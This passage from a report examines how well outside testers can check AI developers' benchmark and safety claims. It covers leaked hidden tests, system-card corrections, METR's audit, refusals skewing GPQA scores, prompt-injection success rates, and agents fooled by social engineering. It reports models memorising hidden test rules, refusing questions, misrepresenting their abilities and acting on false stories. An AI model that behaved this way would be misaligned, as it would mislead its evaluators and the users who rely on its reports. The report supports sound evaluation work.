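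Leaks can also affect newer tests of agents. The same researchers repeated another group's experiment with Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where hidden tests check the agent's work. On 9 of 63 tasks, Kimi's output included rules that were in the hidden tests but not in its instructions, compared with one task for its predecessor. A difference that large would appear by chance about one time in fifty.

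In one task, Kimi had to harmonise a melody in the style of Bach. When the researchers asked it to list its instructions, it gave the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checked. A music student might guess those ranges from a textbook, so this example is less convincing than a copied typing error, but it is still odd that Kimi listed them as instructions.

They also tested two models on slightly altered versions of 89 DeepSWE tasks. Kimi's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Some of the altered tasks may be harder than the originals, so familiarity with the test may not explain the whole drop.

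OpenAI and Artificial Analysis tested Astra on these same two benchmarks. The study didn't include Astra and gives no evidence that Astra had memorised anything. But the two testers' close agreement on Terminal-Bench is not evidence against a leak.

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of fixing bugs in real software. It said that models had seen some of the problems in training, and that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. The first flaw raises scores and the second lowers them, so it is unclear whether scores are too high or too low overall. An independent tester who reran the benchmark with the same tests would have reproduced both flaws.

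### Corrections and audits

Developers sometimes correct their own reports. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 lists two corrections, dated 24 November 2025, about ARC-AGI-1, the older set of grid puzzles. The card had said that Anthropic trained the model only on the benchmark's public training puzzles, but the training had also included the public test puzzles. The card's chart had shown scores on the test puzzles, and Anthropic replaced those scores with ARC Prize's results on a semi-private set not used in training.

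Because of the two mistakes, the original chart showed Opus 4.5's results on puzzles from a set it had trained on, while the text said it had not trained on that set. Anthropic deserves credit for listing the corrections at the front of the document. A trustworthy replacement was available because an outside organisation had withheld some puzzles.

Anthropic ran most of the tests in that system card itself and labels the few that outsiders ran. For dangerous abilities, it used the highest score that any version of the model achieved during training. This is a cautious way to judge whether a model could be dangerous, but it would be misleading in an advertisement.

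A reader can also criticise a system card without running the model. The card for Opus 4.8 describes about 2,600 automated audits in which one AI model tested Opus 4.8 and others judged its behaviour. The judges were also Claude models, so they may share its blind spots, as Seymour shared Claudius's. The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own audits of Opus 4.8, which are a useful check but covered fewer scenarios.

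According to the same card, Anthropic's safeguards make up for much of the model's weakness to prompt injection. But in computer use, attackers with 200 attempts succeeded in 57% of the scenarios even with safeguards on, compared with 14.3% for Opus 4.7.

Companies can also understate what their models do. In November 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published an audit of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. With access to internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It judged that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic released new models four days after the audit, its first release since then according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026).

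A company would benefit both from overstating its benchmark scores, because high scores attract customers, and from understating risk, because low estimates reassure regulators and the public. METR's finding therefore doesn't mean that the errors cancel out. It also doesn't show that Anthropic understated the acceleration on purpose, because the evidence may have been harder to interpret in August.

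Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. That reason is plausible, but the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR's judgement instead of checking it. A second auditor with the same access could check that judgement without making the evidence public.

### Obstacles for outside testers

Outsiders can test only what a developer lets them use. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's safety filters and data rules hindered testing of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic required every user to let it keep their questions and the model's answers for 30 days. ARC Prize refused to run its verified tests on those terms because this would have exposed its private puzzles.

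The filters made other results hard to interpret. Fable 5 refused some of the GPQA Diamond questions when Vals AI, an independent tester, ran the benchmark. With Opus 4.8 answering those questions instead, the score was 93.2%, the second best in Vals AI's ranking. When Vals AI counted the refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.6%, in 94th place. Neither score measures how well Fable 5 would have done if it had answered every question. A developer can measure that by switching the filters off.

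Independent testers still can't check every claim about newer models. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Mythos has weaker safeguards and is available only to organisations Anthropic has approved. Testers without that approval can measure what most customers get from Fable, but they can't check claims about the underlying model's abilities in biology or cybersecurity.

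Cost is another obstacle. Fable 5.2 produced 275 million output tokens when Artificial Analysis ran its index. At the public price of $40 per million, those tokens would cost $11,000, and the much larger input would cost extra. A university group that can afford only one run will have wider margins of error than the developer, and may not be able to tell whether a five-point gap is real.

Testers may also depend on the companies they test. OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath is the clearest case, but testers also need early access to publish results on launch day, and the developer can refuse it. Artificial Analysis, for example, tested Fable 5 before its launch. There is no evidence that early access affected the scores, but results from several testers with different sources of income would be more convincing than results from one.

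A low independent score may also be the tester's fault. Outside testers often know less than the developer about how to prompt a model, and they may use a weaker harness. The harness can change a score greatly, as Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show, but it doesn't always. GPT-5 Pro solved six of FrontierMath's hardest problems in OpenAI's web app and six in Epoch's harness, though only four of the problems were the same.

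Many outside tests use a language model to judge the answers, and the choice of judge affects the result. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) checked 15 expectations that one model would beat another. When the same judge marked the same answers ten times, 12 of the 15 held up every time. Only eight held up with every judge that marked them. So a tester can repeat an experiment exactly, get the same ranking and still be wrong about which model people would prefer.

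Ayyagari also found that, in a ranking of ten models, four to six of the nine gaps between neighbouring models were too small to distinguish from noise. Most of that noise came from the limited number of questions, so a more consistent judge wouldn't remove it.

### Who has checked the claims about robustness?

Outsiders have replicated claims about robustness much less than claims about capability. None of the nine tests in Artificial Analysis' current index measures whether an agent resists deception. In OpenAI's announcement of Astra, four of the six alignment measures are internal tests, which nobody else can rerun unless OpenAI shares them. One of the six coding measures is internal.

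Some of the best current comparisons come from rival companies. In Anthropic's prompt injection test, Opus 5 was much harder to attack than Sol. OpenAI tested several models on computer tasks it had chosen to bring out misbehaviour, and reports failure rates of 2.4% for Astra, 11.5% for Opus 5 and 22.0% for Sol. Each company's newest model did best in that company's own test, which is a good reason to want a neutral tester.

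OpenAI and Anthropic both found Opus 5 safer than Sol. OpenAI had little reason to favour Opus 5, so its result gives some support to Anthropic's. But the companies tested different things, and an agent that resists hidden commands can still delete the wrong file on its own.

Independent tests sometimes support the direction of a developer's claim but not its size. OpenAI reports that Astra made misleading claims about its own abilities in 4.2% of cases in an internal test, down from 12.2% for Sol. On a test of general knowledge, Artificial Analysis measured a hallucination rate of 51% for Astra, down from 92% for Sol. Both results suggest that Astra is less likely than Sol to make things up, but the independent result is much less reassuring.

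A developer's report of no failures is especially hard to check. OpenAI, for example, found that Astra never went beyond its permitted targets. If Astra had 100 chances to do so, that result would still be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

The evidence on social engineering comes mostly from separate experiments rather than reruns of earlier ones. SEA, the tests of browser agents and the two weeks of attacks on six agents used different models, attackers and tasks, but they all found that agents act on false stories they could have questioned. This agreement makes the general finding fairly reliable, but the individual percentages are less certain because each comes from one group's experiment.

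Repeating a benchmark exactly is also less useful for testing robustness than for testing mathematics. A mathematics problem stays equally hard if nobody leaks the answer, but developers train their models against known attacks, and fraudsters invent new ones. An outsider who repeated a year-old set of scams could confirm the developer's figure without testing a scam that first appeared last week. Testers would learn more by running the old attacks first and then giving new attackers the same number of attempts. If the new attackers succeeded far more often, the model had probably learned to recognise the old scams without becoming much harder to fool.
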